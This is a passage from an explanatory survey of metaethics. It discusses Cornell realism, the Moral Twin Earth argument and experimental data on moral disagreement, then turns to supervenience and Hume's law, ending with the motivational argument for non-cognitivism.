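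Still, Boyd does say what goodness is in largely non-moral words, such as "needs" and "friendship". Sturgeon doesn't think a naturalist has to do even that, and Väyrynen agrees. In Jonathan Dancy's terms, which Väyrynen uses, a "two-term" naturalist like Boyd gives a moral property a second, non-moral name, while a "one-term" naturalist claims only that the property is natural. Sturgeon suspects that Moore's followers assumed every natural property has a non-moral name. Without this assumption, the failure of every definition of "good" shows only that goodness has no other name. Scientists often have to invent names for properties nobody had noticed before, so a missing name is weak evidence that a property isn't natural.

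The difference matters for Hume's law. If Boyd is right, inquiry could eventually give us a principle that takes us from non-moral descriptions to conclusions about goodness, although the principle won't be analytic. If Sturgeon is right, there may be no such principle that we can state. He could then explain why nobody has found one, but he could not offer the water analogy in full, since "H2O" is a second name for water. (Parfit thought that our concepts rule out identities of this kind, an impression that Copp traces to the way people learn morality.)

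### Where the comparison with water may fail

"Good" is like "water" in several respects. People can use both words competently without a definition, be wrong about what the words apply to, and improve their beliefs through experience.

But Sayre-McCord points out in *Good on Twin Earth* that although we defer to chemists about what water is, we don't defer to any science about what is good. When we change our minds about what is just or obligatory, it is because our moral theory has changed, and discoveries in psychology or biology matter only if they are relevant according to that theory. A psychologist can show that solitary confinement damages prisoners, but she can't show by experiment whether that damage makes the practice unjust.

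Boyd can accept some of this, because moral inquiry on his account includes adjusting moral principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. He claims that scientists do much the same when they weigh theories against observations and trained hunches. But two people might agree about all of psychology and history and still disagree about whether it is right to kill one person to save five, and it is hard to see what further observation could help them. Boyd expects that agreement on non-moral questions would remove almost all the moral disagreements that arise in ordinary life. He offers little evidence for this prediction, and people have never agreed on all non-moral questions, so it has not been tested. Where moral disagreement would remain, he thinks there may be no answer, as with borderline cases of health.

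### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam introduced the original Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. People there call it "water". Most philosophers agree with Putnam that their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H2O, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. If a visitor from Earth says of a glass of XYZ, "That isn't water," and a local says, "Yes, it is," both can be right, since they are talking about different substances. A causal theory of reference explains this well.

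Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons then imagined *Moral* Twin Earth. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, describes a version with the word "good". On both planets, people use "good" to assess actions and institutions, they are usually disposed to do what they call good, and they give such judgments special importance when deciding what to do. But on Earth, we suppose, the property of maximising happiness regulates the use of the word, while on Moral Twin Earth it is the property of being something one could will as a universal law, as in Kant's ethics. The argument against Boyd, which applies equally to "right", is this:

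1. If Boyd's theory is true, a moral word refers to the property that regulates its use.
2. Different properties regulate the use of "good" on the two planets.
3. So if Boyd's theory is true, "good" refers to different properties on the two planets, and an Earthling who calls an act good does not contradict a Twin Earthling who says that it is not good.
4. But they plainly do contradict each other. They have different beliefs about goodness, and are not using one word for two things.
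5. So Boyd's theory is false.

The argument in *Troubles for new wave moral semantics* (Horgan and Timmons 1992) is meant to revive Moore's, as the paper's subtitle indicates. Cornell realists could dismiss Moore's original open question because people can doubt a true identity before they have the evidence for it. The new argument supposes that we have the evidence. If chemists establish that H2O is what regulates our use of "water", nobody who understands the situation can still wonder whether water is H2O. But if historians established that the property of maximising happiness regulates our use of "good", we could still sensibly ask whether it is always good to maximise happiness, even though this kind of inquiry was supposed to settle the question.

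Non-cognitivists can explain this easily. The two communities give "good" the same practical role, and if a word with this role expresses approval, then Earthlings and Twin Earthlings disagree because they approve of different things. Hare had told a similar story in 1952 about a missionary who meets cannibals. The cannibals call people good for collecting scalps, but the missionary translates their word as "good" because they use it to commend. Boyd, by contrast, thinks we recognise a foreign word as moral because people use it in discussing human goods and harms. People on Moral Twin Earth do discuss well-being, so on both accounts we can translate their word as "good", but only Hare treats the practical role as decisive.

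### Can Boyd's theory survive?

Väyrynen argues that critics have overlooked part of Boyd's theory. For "good" to refer to goodness, people must be able to get closer to the truth about goodness by continuing to reason. So we should ask what would happen if both communities went on reasoning well. If they would eventually agree, Boyd's theory implies that they were talking about the same property and had competing theories of it, as Horgan and Timmons think. If they would never agree, even without any bias, the communities must differ in the role they give the word, in their starting beliefs or in how reliable their methods are. Väyrynen thinks that once we imagine such a difference clearly, it is no longer obvious that they mean the same thing by "good".

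The reply works for communities that would converge, but it is less convincing for those that would not. Suppose that after a thousand years of careful argument, Earthlings would still push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, and Twin Earthlings would still refuse. Even if each community has become very reliable about the property that regulates its own word "good", it still seems natural to say that they disagree about whether pushing him would be good.

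Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, questions whether this reaction is evidence at all. Putnam asked people to apply their own word, "water", to an unusual case, which competent speakers can do. Horgan and Timmons instead ask whether a word in an invented language means the same as one of ours. According to Dowell, speaking English does not equip anyone to answer that.

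Sinhababu avoids this problem with a story about one person. An astronaut wakes up with a head injury on an alien planet. A nurse tells her that she comes from either C-Earth, where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, or D-Earth, where treating others as ends in themselves does. The nurse asks whether it would be right to push the man off the bridge, and the astronaut answers that it would be wrong. Investigators discover that her spaceship came from C-Earth, so the injury has probably scrambled her moral judgment. According to the causal theory, she should conclude that pushing him is right. Sinhababu thinks, plausibly, that she has no reason to draw this conclusion. By contrast, if she had learned that XYZ regulates her community's use of "water", she would accept that water is XYZ.

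In a more political case, he supposes that race, class and gender hierarchies turn out to be the strongest influence, over the whole of history, on how people use "right". The causal theory would then imply that racism is right, but nobody who opposes racism would accept this as a reason to change her mind. Boyd would presumably call such influences distortions, as he does with the class interests behind the divine right of kings. But he would then need to know which influences are distortions and which one fixes the reference, and a racist society could become steadily more accurate about who belongs to which race. Sinhababu's cases seem more damaging than the original Moral Twin Earth because they don't depend on anyone's views about meaning or disagreement.

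David Merli and David Copp try to explain the disagreement without a shared property. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Merli (2002) argues that the story is underdescribed and loses its force once the details are filled in, and that we should revise our first reaction if we take its stipulations seriously. He also proposes combining realism about moral judgments with expressivism about the final "ought" before action. Copp similarly distinguishes moral judgments from judgments about what to do all things considered. On this approach, Earthlings and Twin Earthlings refer to different properties in their moral judgments but still disagree about what to do. Sinhababu objects that this doesn't help the astronaut. She would have to say that pushing the man is morally right but that she doesn't care much about morality, when she has been given no reason to think that pushing him is right.

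Other realists change the theory of reference. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) notes that Brink proposed an alternative account of causal regulation because Cornell realists had trouble with disagreement. Sayre-McCord suggests that our moral beliefs are regulated by the kinds that matter normatively, not those that matter for causal explanation. Mark van Roojen replies in *Knowing Enough to Disagree* (2006), roughly, that the subject a word belongs to limits what it can refer to. If ethics is about what people have reason to do, "good" on both planets can refer to the same reason-giving property, and at least one community is mistaken about it. This would also explain how the astronaut can think that her community was wrong. But the naturalist then has to explain which properties matter normatively, or give us reasons, and Boyd's appeal to causes was supposed to make such an explanation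 unnecessary.

### What people say about disagreeing with aliens

Horgan and Timmons rely on their own sense of what is clear. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe tested the related assumption that when two people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them must be incorrect.

Their participants, recruited online, read about Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. Sam says Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim says he did. For some participants, Sam came from the same culture as Jim. For others, a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial replaced Sam. Each participant answered one question on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Some rated whether at least one of the two judgments must be incorrect. Others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No" or, in the second experiment,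 whether the speakers disagreed. The third experiment added a factual dispute with an extraterrestrial about whether Napoleon went into battle in a helicopter.

| Experiment | Dispute | Mean for "No" or disagreement | Mean for "at least one must be incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (248 people) | Moral, same culture | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | Moral, other culture | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | Moral, extraterrestrial | 5.4 | 3.8 |
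| 2 (521 people) | Moral, same culture | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | Moral, other culture | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | Moral, extraterrestrial | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 (299 people) | Moral, extraterrestrial | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | Factual, extraterrestrial | 5.6 | 5.2 |

In all three experiments, people were significantly more inclined to see a moral disagreement with an alien than to say that someone must be incorrect. There was no significant difference in the case of Napoleon's helicopter. Khoo and Knobe conclude that people can disagree morally without making claims that can't both be true. They suggest that such speakers are making incompatible proposals about what to accept in the conversation.

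If this is right, the fourth step of the argument against Boyd needs more support, because the two communities may disagree even though "good" refers to a different property in each. But the evidence is limited. Averages of 3.7 to 4.2 are close to the middle of the scale, so they show that people are divided or unsure, not that most think both speakers could be correct. No participant answered both questions. The aliens' psychology is also radically different from ours, whereas Horgan and Timmons make the Twin Earthlings as similar to us as they can. Finally, the vignettes don't mention which property regulates a word.

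Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, tested the "water" half of the comparison. Horgan and Timmons need competent speakers to agree that words like "water" are rigid designators, meaning that each word picks out the same kind of thing in every possible situation. Wisdom found that intuitions about this are mixed. That weakens the contrast between "water" and "good", but it hardly helps Boyd, who modelled his account of "good" on the same view of scientific words.

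### Does non-cognitivism explain the disagreement better?

Non-cognitivism explains better than Boyd's original theory why Earthlings and Twin Earthlings disagree. It needs only the fact that they approve of different things, which is part of the thought experiment. It also explains why the investigators' report doesn't move the astronaut, since learning what has influenced her community's language gives her no reason to approve of pushing anyone off a bridge.

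But the disagreement is not good evidence that moral judgements are attitudes. Realists also believe that people have attitudes and plans, so they can follow Merli and Copp and say that the two communities disagree about what to do. A non-naturalist can explain the astronaut's reaction by saying that wrongness is a further property that no fact about language reveals. An error theorist can say that she is thinking of such a property, although it doesn't exist. Her case counts against the claim that causal regulation fixes what "right" refers to, and cognitivists of several kinds reject that claim.

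Khoo and Knobe's results are awkward for modern expressivists too. Given Blackburn's minimalism about truth, anyone who judges that the stabbing was wrong should conclude that the alien is mistaken, yet many participants hesitated to say that at least one speaker had to be mistaken. Ayer thought moral judgments were neither true nor false, so he could more easily accept disagreement without error, but he could not say that both speakers were correct.

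Cornell realists can lose the argument about Moral Twin Earth and still keep their explanation of the conceptual gap, because that explanation requires only that words with different meanings can name the same property. But they haven't explained why the question about goodness stays open when the matching question about water closes. Non-cognitivists and non-naturalists each have an explanation of that difference. A naturalist who adopts van Roojen's approach could have one too, if he can say what makes a natural property reason-giving.

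## Supervenience and the argument that moral properties must be natural

Suppose a bank manager embezzles her clients' money, and this is wrong. Almost everyone thinks that another embezzlement exactly like it, with the same sums, the same trusting clients and the same consequences, would also have to be wrong. For the second one to be right, something else about it would have to be different, for instance that the manager needed the money to pay a ransom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* uses this example to introduce supervenience, the thesis that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference.

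Philosophers who agree on little else in metaethics accept supervenience. But it is in tension with Hume's law, because it connects moral claims closely to the facts from which the law separates them. Frank Jackson argues that the connection is so close that moral properties must be descriptive, in which case there is no metaphysical gap. Tristram McPherson argues that non-naturalists can't explain the connection. Simon Blackburn thinks that realists in general can't explain it if there is also a conceptual gap, but that non-cognitivists can.

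### How strong the claim is

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Weak supervenience compares acts within a single world. It allows that in some worlds acts are right whenever they maximise happiness, and in others whenever they pass Kant's universal-law test. Strong supervenience compares acts across all possible worlds and so rules this out.

The kind of necessity matters too. Nothing could be gold without atoms that have 79 protons, but people had to discover this, so it isn't a conceptual truth, meaning one that follows from the meanings of words. Philosophers call this kind of necessity metaphysical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that supervenience is a conceptual truth. If someone told us that two acts were alike in every other way but that one was right and the other wrong, we would wonder whether he understood the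 words. But it is far less plausible that the specific connections, such as the one between the facts of the embezzlement and its wrongness, are conceptual truths. A popular compromise is therefore that it is a conceptual truth that every moral property a thing has is connected, with metaphysical necessity, to *some* non-moral property, but that we can't work out which one from the meanings of the words.

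In *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, McPherson (2011) defends the claim by generalising from cases. It seems impossible for another world to be just like ours except that the Rwandan genocide was wonderful there. The same goes for everyday promises, and no one has found a convincing exception. Accepting one general connection is simpler than accepting a long list of separate ones.

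It is hard to say what moral properties supervene on. If we say "natural properties", a theist may object that God's wishes also make a moral difference. If we say "non-moral properties", someone who thinks that goodness just is pleasantness may object that two worlds could differ only in how pleasant they are, which for her is a moral difference. Nicholas Sturgeon, the Cornell realist, concluded that each philosopher's supervenience claim merely reflects that philosopher's other views. McPherson answers with a technical definition. A *base* property is any property except moral properties that are in a class of their own, as non-naturalists believe, and properties that can be defined only by mentioning them. Naturalists don't believe in such moral properties, so for them moral properties are base properties and supervenience is trivially true. Supervenience connects two different sorts of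 thing only for non-naturalists.

### Why supervenience does not refute Hume's law

Strong supervenience implies that the non-moral facts metaphysically necessitate the moral ones. So if the embezzlement is wrong, the non-moral facts about it make it impossible for it to be right, and in one sense we can derive its wrongness from them. Anyone who accepts strong supervenience should therefore admit that Hume's law would be false if "follows from" covered every metaphysically necessary connection.

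"Follows from" has a narrower meaning in both the logical and the conceptual versions of the law. If a ring is gold, it necessarily contains atoms with 79 protons, but we can't learn this from logic or from the meaning of "gold". Pigden makes the corresponding point about the statement that if there are non-moral facts of a certain kind, then there is a moral fact of a certain kind. Even if this statement is necessarily true, it isn't *logically* true, so supervenience doesn't threaten the logical version.

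Adding supervenience as a premise doesn't help either. We can infer from it and a full description of the embezzlement that any embezzlement exactly like it has the same moral status, but not what that status is. If we already know that the first embezzlement was wrong, we can conclude that the second was too, but that the first was wrong is a moral premise. Two matching complete descriptions give us at most the conclusion "If the first was wrong, so was the second." People can accept this whatever their moral standards are, so it threatens the law no more than Prior's example about tea does.

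Supervenience is compatible with Russell's proof, which shows that facts don't entail an "ought" by changing which worlds count as superb and leaving the facts alone. Supervenience requires a single model to treat exactly similar acts alike. Russell compares different models, each of which can apply its own standards consistently, and supervenience doesn't determine which model's standards are correct. A critic who says that supervenience makes Russell's change impossible, because the same facts must always go with the same moral truths, is confusing variation within a model with variation between models.

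The objection has more force against someone who, like Russell, thinks that logic includes principles about necessity and obligation. She considers several such principles, for example that whatever is necessary is permissible. To defend Hume's law against them, one can deny that the inference is valid, deny that its conclusion is normative, deny that its premise is descriptive, or limit the law. Russell limits the law, while Pigden would deny that the inference is valid. In the case of supervenience, Russell can also deny that the inference is valid, without accepting Pigden's narrow view of logic. She would have a problem only if logic also included specific moral connections, for instance that embezzling under such and such conditions is wrong, and hardly anyone believes that it does.

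### Jackson's argument from coextension

Jackson has a much more ambitious use for supervenience. Apart from his proposal for defining moral words by their place in folk morality, he argues that moral properties must be descriptive whatever the moral words mean. A descriptive word, for Jackson, is roughly one that belongs on the "is" side of the debate about "is" and "ought". McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, set out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

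1. If two possible acts are exactly alike descriptively, and so are the worlds they belong to, then either both are right or neither is.
2. For each possible right act, there is a complete description, in purely descriptive words, of the act and its world.
3. By step 1, any act that fits one of these descriptions is right.
4. Join all the descriptions with "or", and call the result *D*. By step 3, any act that is D is right.
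5. Every possible right act is D, because its own description is on the list.
6. So, necessarily, an act is right if and only if it is D.
7. If two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are one property.
8. So rightness is the property of being D, which is a descriptive property.

Suppose there are only three right acts in all the possible worlds. Omar returns a wallet to the woman who dropped it. Beth breaks a promise to meet a friend so that she can pull a child out of a canal. Carlos tells the police where a kidnapper is hiding. D1 is a description of everything about Omar's act in descriptive words, including how the woman felt, what she spent the money on and what was happening on the other side of the world. D2 and D3 are similar descriptions for Beth and Carlos. An act is then D if it fits D1, D2 or D3.

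All three acts are D. Any other act that is D must fit one of the descriptions, say D2. It would then be exactly like Beth's act, including every detail of the world around it, and by supervenience it would also be right. So an act is right if and only if it is D.

The real list would be infinitely long, and the acts on it might have nothing in common that we could state in descriptive words. Jackson accepts this, and says that we may need moral language in practice to pick out the similarities between the acts. But he denies that there is any feature beyond those similarities for moral words to refer to.

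The argument's conclusion is that moral properties are descriptive, which is weaker than the claim that they are *natural*. McNaughton and Rawling observe that the property of being commanded by God seems to be descriptive by Jackson's test but isn't natural. To conclude that rightness is natural, we would have to assume that it supervenes on natural properties alone, which a theist would deny. Still, even the weaker conclusion would be a problem for Moore and Enoch, who think that rightness is neither natural nor supernatural.

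It would not help anyone derive an "ought", however. To compile the list, we would first have to know which possible acts are right, and we can't learn this from the argument. Even someone who had the list probably couldn't use it. The argument threatens the metaphysical gap, but a Cornell realist could accept all of it and keep the conceptual gap.

### Triangular and trilateral

Non-naturalists who accept strong supervenience usually attack step 7. Necessarily, a closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides. Step 7 therefore implies that being triangular and being trilateral are the same property, though one seems to be about angles and the other about sides. Similarly, Kurt Gödel proved that in elementary logic the arguments we can prove by following the rules are exactly those that have no counterexamples. This took a difficult proof, and it would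 be odd to say that Gödel had been studying only one property all along.

A defender of step 7 can reply that there are two concepts here but only one property, as with "water" and "H2O". David Lewis, asked whether we want to call triangularity and trilaterality two properties, answered, "Sometimes we do, sometimes we don't." Campbell Brown gives a reason not to count two. He thinks that we should believe in a property only if it helps to explain something, and that it can do so only by distinguishing some possibilities from others. Rightness doesn't distinguish any possibilities that the property of being D doesn't already distinguish.

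Kit Fine has given many philosophers a reason to doubt that possibilities are all that matters to what a thing is. Necessarily, if Socrates exists, he belongs to the set whose only member is Socrates. But Fine holds that belonging to this set is no part of what it is to be Socrates, as McPherson and Plunkett explain in *Ground, Essence, and the Metaphysics of Metanormative Non-Naturalism*. If he is right, facts about what a thing *is* can be more fine-grained than facts about what is necessarily true of it. Likewise, being right and being D might always go together even though what it is to be right is not what it is to be D.

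Suppose that Anne has a reason to read to Betty because this would please them both. McNaughton and Rawling also argue that if something has one property *because* it has another, the two properties can't be the same, since nothing is the case because of itself. This would rule out any identity between a normative property and a descriptive one, however simple the descriptive one was. But naturalists can fairly ask whether "because" always works like this. We can say that a gas is hot because its molecules are moving quickly, and many philosophers still think that its heat just is the motion of its molecules.

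So the "because" argument doesn't refute Jackson, but he hasn't given Enoch a strong reason to accept step 7 either. McNaughton and Rawling concede that Jackson's conclusion is hard to deny if a property is the set of its possible instances. That definition is useful in some parts of philosophy, but a non-naturalist has no reason to adopt it for rightness, since it rules out from the start her view that rightness differs from a natural property with the same possible instances.

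Bart Streumer accepts a version of Jackson's argument but uses it to defend an error theory. In *Unbelievable Errors* (2017) he argues that if there were normative properties, they would have to be identical to descriptive properties, but that normative judgements ascribe properties that could not be descriptive. He concludes that there are no normative properties and that normative judgements, which he takes to be beliefs, are therefore all mistaken. He thinks that this theory is true but that nobody can really believe it. Someone who shares Enoch's intuition that normative facts are just too different from natural ones might reach the same conclusion if Jackson persuaded her of step 7. She could also take the intuition as evidence against step 7, which is a purely theoretical claim and much less familiar than the thought that some things matter.

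Error theorists can argue that if nothing is right or wrong, then no two acts differ in whether they are right or wrong. But to explain supervenience this way, they have to say that nothing *could* be right or wrong, because supervenience is about all possible acts and not just those in our world. If supervenience is a conceptual truth, they also have to say that the concepts of right and wrong rule out anything's being right or wrong.

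### The objection from unexplained necessity

McPherson's objection to non-naturalism does not need step 7. He allows that rightness might be distinct from every base property, and asks why, in that case, the two can't vary independently. In outline:

1. No two possible worlds that are alike in all base respects can differ morally.
2. Non-naturalists have to treat this as an unexplained necessary connection between two very different kinds of property.
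3. If a view is committed to unexplained necessary connections of this sort, that counts significantly against it.
4. So supervenience counts significantly against non-naturalism.

The third premise is a weaker version of Hume's dictum, the principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. Scarlet and red are a problem for the dictum, because they are distinct properties and yet nothing can be scarlet without being red. McPherson's premise allows this connection because we can explain it. Being scarlet is a way of being red, so when we understand what it is to be red, we can see why scarlet things must be red. He objects only to necessary connections that no one can explain, and he counts these against a theory, though its other merits could in principle outweigh them.

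Naturalists can avoid this problem. If wrongness is the property of producing less happiness than one could, two acts with the same base properties are either both wrong or both not wrong. Brooks (2019) argues more generally in *General Arguments against Ethical Naturalism* that any set of properties trivially supervenes on a larger set that includes it. A naturalist who defines wrongness by its role can give a similar explanation. If a vending machine is anything that takes in money and reliably gives out sweets, two physically identical machines can't differ in whether they are vending machines, as long as only physical things can play this role. Boyd's view that goodness is a cluster of human goods probably also avoids the problem, since the cluster consists of natural properties and natural connections between them. However, McPherson leaves open whether some naturalists who reject reduction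 have the same problem as Enoch.

This is an advantage for naturalism even if no one has found the correct identity. But until naturalists can say what wrongness is, they have only the form of an explanation. A non-naturalist may reasonably prefer a theory that leaves one thing unexplained to one that relies on an identity no proposal has yet supplied.

### What non-naturalists can say

David Enoch accepts supervenience, and an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* associates him with the reply that explaining it would be good, but that failing to do so doesn't count especially heavily against a theory. Since McPherson considers this failure a significant but not decisive problem, the two may disagree less than it appears. Enoch can weigh the problem against his claim that normative truths are indispensable for deliberation. However, it also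 affects his case for non-naturalism, because, as McPherson and Plunkett point out, the closer the connection between normative and natural facts, the more we may suspect that the "just too different" intuition reflects a difference in our concepts, not in the world.

Other non-naturalists look for an explanation in morality itself. McNaughton and Rawling propose fundamental principles, the same in every possible world, about what is a reason for what. If a principle makes it wrong in every world to cause pain for fun, then two exactly similar acts of causing pain for fun can't differ in whether they are wrong. This explains why particular acts follow a pattern. But a critic will ask why the principles couldn't have been different, and if there is no answer, an unexplained necessity remains in the principles. Some philosophers think we need fundamental laws of this kind to explain how facts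 depend on each other in other parts of metaphysics. If they are right, non-naturalists aren't asking for special treatment.

Russ Shafer-Landau and Terence Cuneo offer an explanation based on moral concepts. They argue that the nature of these concepts makes some substantial moral claims true, such as the claim that it is wrong, other things being equal, to kill people for fun. On their view, concepts are abstract objects that exist independently of our minds, and facts about them can help explain which acts are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that supervenience covers every moral difference, so they would need to explain all necessary moral truths this way, but they claim to explain only some.

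A more important problem here is that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's explanation would weaken the conceptual version of Hume's law, which non-naturalism was supposed to explain. If it is a conceptual truth that killing people for fun is wrong, then a moral conclusion follows conceptually from a non-moral description. They could still say that no *verbal* definition licenses the inference, because they distinguish truths about concepts from truths about the meanings of words.

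Stephanie Leary looks for an explanation in the essences of properties, that is, in what it is to have them. She wants to avoid the naturalist view that being wrong consists in something natural, so she proposes a third class of properties, which she calls hybrid. The essence of a hybrid property guarantees that something has it just when certain base properties are present, and that whenever something has it, a certain moral property is present too. Suppose, for example, that it is part of what pain is that creatures feel it when their nerves are in a certain state, and also that it is bad. Then that state of the nerves necessarily brings something bad with it, although nerves are no part of what it is to be bad.

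*Essentially grounded non-naturalism and normative supervenience* (2017) calls this solution ingenious but denies that the properties it needs exist. The example of pain shows why one might doubt that they do. Most people would agree that pain is bad, but saying that badness is part of what pain is goes further. Someone who took a purely medical view of pain, and had no opinion about whether it was bad, would seem to be missing something about value more than about pain. And if there are hybrid properties, we can ask why their essences join two such different things. Leary may answer that it makes no sense to ask why something has the essence it has. That is a fair answer about gold, but less satisfying about an essence that seems designed to solve a problem.

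### Normative necessity

Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen reject McPherson's first premise. They think that moral truths follow from the facts with only normative necessity, not *metaphysical* necessity. Normative necessity is similar to the necessity of laws of nature. Nothing can travel faster than light, but many philosophers think that something could have done so if the laws had been different. In the same way, fundamental moral laws might hold in our world and in every world with the same moral laws, but not in every possible world.

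According to Fine and Rosen, a world with exactly the same non-moral facts as ours but different moral laws, in which the bank manager did nothing wrong, is therefore metaphysically possible. This removes the unexplained metaphysical necessity. It would also widen the gap between "is" and "ought", because the non-moral facts would no longer necessitate any moral truth, even metaphysically.

Most people will find such a world hard to accept. Rosen himself has called supervenience "the least controversial thesis in metaethics". He suggests that it seems obvious because it fails only in worlds extremely remote from ours, which we don't consider when we think about embezzlers. This could be right, but remoteness isn't what makes the exceptions hard to imagine, since we can easily imagine worlds with very strange physical laws. When we try to imagine a world just like ours except that the Rwandan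 genocide was wonderful, we seem to be failing to imagine anything rather than imagining a distant possibility.

Henry Sidgwick thought that we have to accept an arbitrary element in physical facts but cannot accept one in ethics. If Rosen is right, a moralist may have to say that we just happen to live in a world in which genocide is wrong, much as a physicist may have to say that the universe just happened to begin in a certain state. Many people will find this worse than an unexplained necessity. We would also still have to explain why normative laws hold with as much necessity as they do.

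### Blackburn's puzzle about mixed worlds

Blackburn's argument is about concepts, and he directs it against realists of every kind. It starts from supervenience and from the conceptual version of Hume's law:

1. It is a conceptual truth that if two acts are alike in all natural respects, they are alike morally.
2. No natural description of an act conceptually entails that the act is wrong, or that it is not wrong.
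3. So, for an act with a given complete natural description, it is conceptually possible that it is wrong and conceptually possible that it is not.
4. But by step 1, it is not conceptually possible that one act with this description is wrong while another is not.

Suppose that someone breaks a promise and produces as much happiness as possible by doing so. Our concepts allow for a world in which all acts exactly like this are wrong, as some followers of Kant might think, and for a world in which none of them are, as utilitarians think. They don't allow for a mixed world, in which some of these acts are wrong and others are not. Blackburn thinks realists can't explain this ban on mixed worlds. If "wrong" names a property, and nothing in our concepts connects this property with any particular natural description, it seems that one act could have the property while another act exactly like it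 did not.

The argument assumes the conceptual gap, so it has no force against analytic naturalists, who reject step 2. James Dreier therefore thinks it begs the question against some of them. It is at least a puzzle for other realists. They already have to explain why there is a conceptual gap, and Blackburn wants them to explain why it stops where it does.

One answer is that other concepts behave like this too. Someone who has forgotten plutonium's atomic number can conceive of its atoms all having 93 protons, and of their all having 94. But if she knows that an element's number of protons is essential to it, she won't think it possible that some plutonium atoms have 93 and others 94. Her ruling out the mixture shows only that she knows something general about elements but not enough about plutonium. Shafer-Landau likewise thinks that the moral pattern reflects the limits of what we can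 learn from our concepts. We know that wrongness depends on an act's other features, but we can't learn which ones merely from having the concept.

The comparison isn't perfect, because we learned from chemistry how elements work, while supervenience is supposed to be a conceptual truth. A realist can say that our concept of wrongness has this feature built in. Blackburn will ask why we have that concept and not one that allows mixed worlds. McPherson suggests a less demanding reply. If we accept supervenience because it generalises from many cases in which it seems impossible for two things to differ only morally, it isn't puzzling that we are surer of it than of any disputed theory about which acts are wrong. On this account supervenience need not be a conceptual truth, so Blackburn's first premise is no longer secure.

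### Do expressivists explain supervenience?

Non-cognitivists have several explanations of why we ban mixed worlds. Since they traditionally deny that there are moral properties, they start from the claim that people make a mistake if they judge two acts differently while believing them alike in all other respects. Hare thought moral judgements serve partly to teach our standards to others, who can learn a standard only if they can see a pattern in what we commend. Blackburn thinks our moral attitudes are supposed to guide decisions, and couldn't do this if we were free to treat exactly similar options differently. Allan Gibbard thinks the requirement comes from the need for a person's plans to be consistent.

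All three have a point about what makes moral talk useful, but Sturgeon and Nick Zangwill object that a habit can be useful without reflecting a conceptual truth. It is useful for shops to charge every customer the same price for the same loaf, but a baker who charges different prices hasn't misunderstood the word "price". These explanations also cover too few cases. To teach standards or make decisions, we need to be consistent only about situations we might face, whereas supervenience applies to all possible worlds. Gibbard's critics ask why planners should have to be consistent across all of them.

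Expressivists could reply that a person who can't give any reason for treating two similar cases differently is only expressing a whim, not moral disapproval. That seems true of many cases. But this reply makes consistency part of what we mean by a moral attitude, and a realist can just as well make it part of what we mean by a moral property. Expressivists would then have no advantage on this point.

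Dreier raised a further difficulty in 2015. Since Blackburn and Gibbard now accept moral properties, they should also accept that no two acts can differ in their *moral properties* without differing in some other respect. Explaining why people who judge similar cases differently are making a mistake does not by itself explain why acts can't differ only in their moral properties, just as a psychologist could explain why everybody believes that no two snowflakes are alike without explaining why this is true.

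Blackburn can answer that the claim about properties is itself a moral claim, and that the only way to explain it is to give moral reasons for treating similar cases alike. But some non-naturalists give McPherson the same kind of answer when they appeal to fundamental moral principles. If it is good enough for Blackburn, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be good enough for them. Blackburn could reply that he, unlike them, doesn't posit properties that the principles have to connect with the natural world. But he can still say this only if expressivists who accept moral properties can explain moral judgements without treating them as representations of those properties. An emotivist such as Ayer doesn't face Dreier's difficulty, because he never claimed that there were moral properties whose supervenience he had to explain.

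## Whether the gap has to be explained by motivation

A nurse can know that a patient is in pain, that the next dose is due and that the doctor has approved it, and still ask herself what to do. If she concludes that she ought to give the dose, she has usually settled that question. Many non-cognitivists think this difference explains the conceptual gap. They argue that no definition of "ought" in descriptive terms can be right, because an "ought" judgement settles what to do and no description does.

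In its usual form, the argument relies on two disputed claims about motivation, but it needs neither supervenience nor Moore's simple property of goodness. Some cognitivists reject one of the two claims. Others agree that "ought" has a special connection with action but hold that "ought" judgements are still beliefs.

### From Moore's question to motivation

In their 1992 survey of ethics, *Toward Fin de siècle Ethics*, Darwall, Gibbard and Railton asked why Moore's question still seems open. They suggested that, for any natural property, we can imagine clear-headed people who know that something has it but find in this no reason or motive to act. If calling a thing good always has some bearing on action, we can still ask whether a thing with that property is good.

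In *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics*, Darwall (2025) quotes their verdict that non-cognitivism was "the real beneficiary" of Moore's argument. He credits the underlying point to Frankena, who wrote in 1942 that ethical judgements seem irreducible because they seem to say that someone *ought* to do something. According to Darwall, normative questions are always about which attitude or action to take in some situation. This makes it tempting to think that a person who concludes she ought to act will be moved to act unless something interferes.

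The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, without the help of a separate desire (motivational internalism).
2. No belief motivates anyone, or gives her a new desire, without the help of a desire she already has (the Humean theory of motivation).
3. So an "ought" judgement is not a belief.
4. If "ought" judgements are attitudes or plans that settle what to do, we can explain the conceptual gap, because no description settles what to do.
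5. No cognitivist theory explains the gap as well.
6. So the conceptual gap is further evidence for non-cognitivism.

The first three steps would establish non-cognitivism even if nobody had noticed a gap. Non-cognitivists can also use the same theory to explain the gap. Someone who doubts step 1 or step 2 could still find steps 4 and 5 persuasive, so refuting the first half of the argument isn't enough to refute the second.

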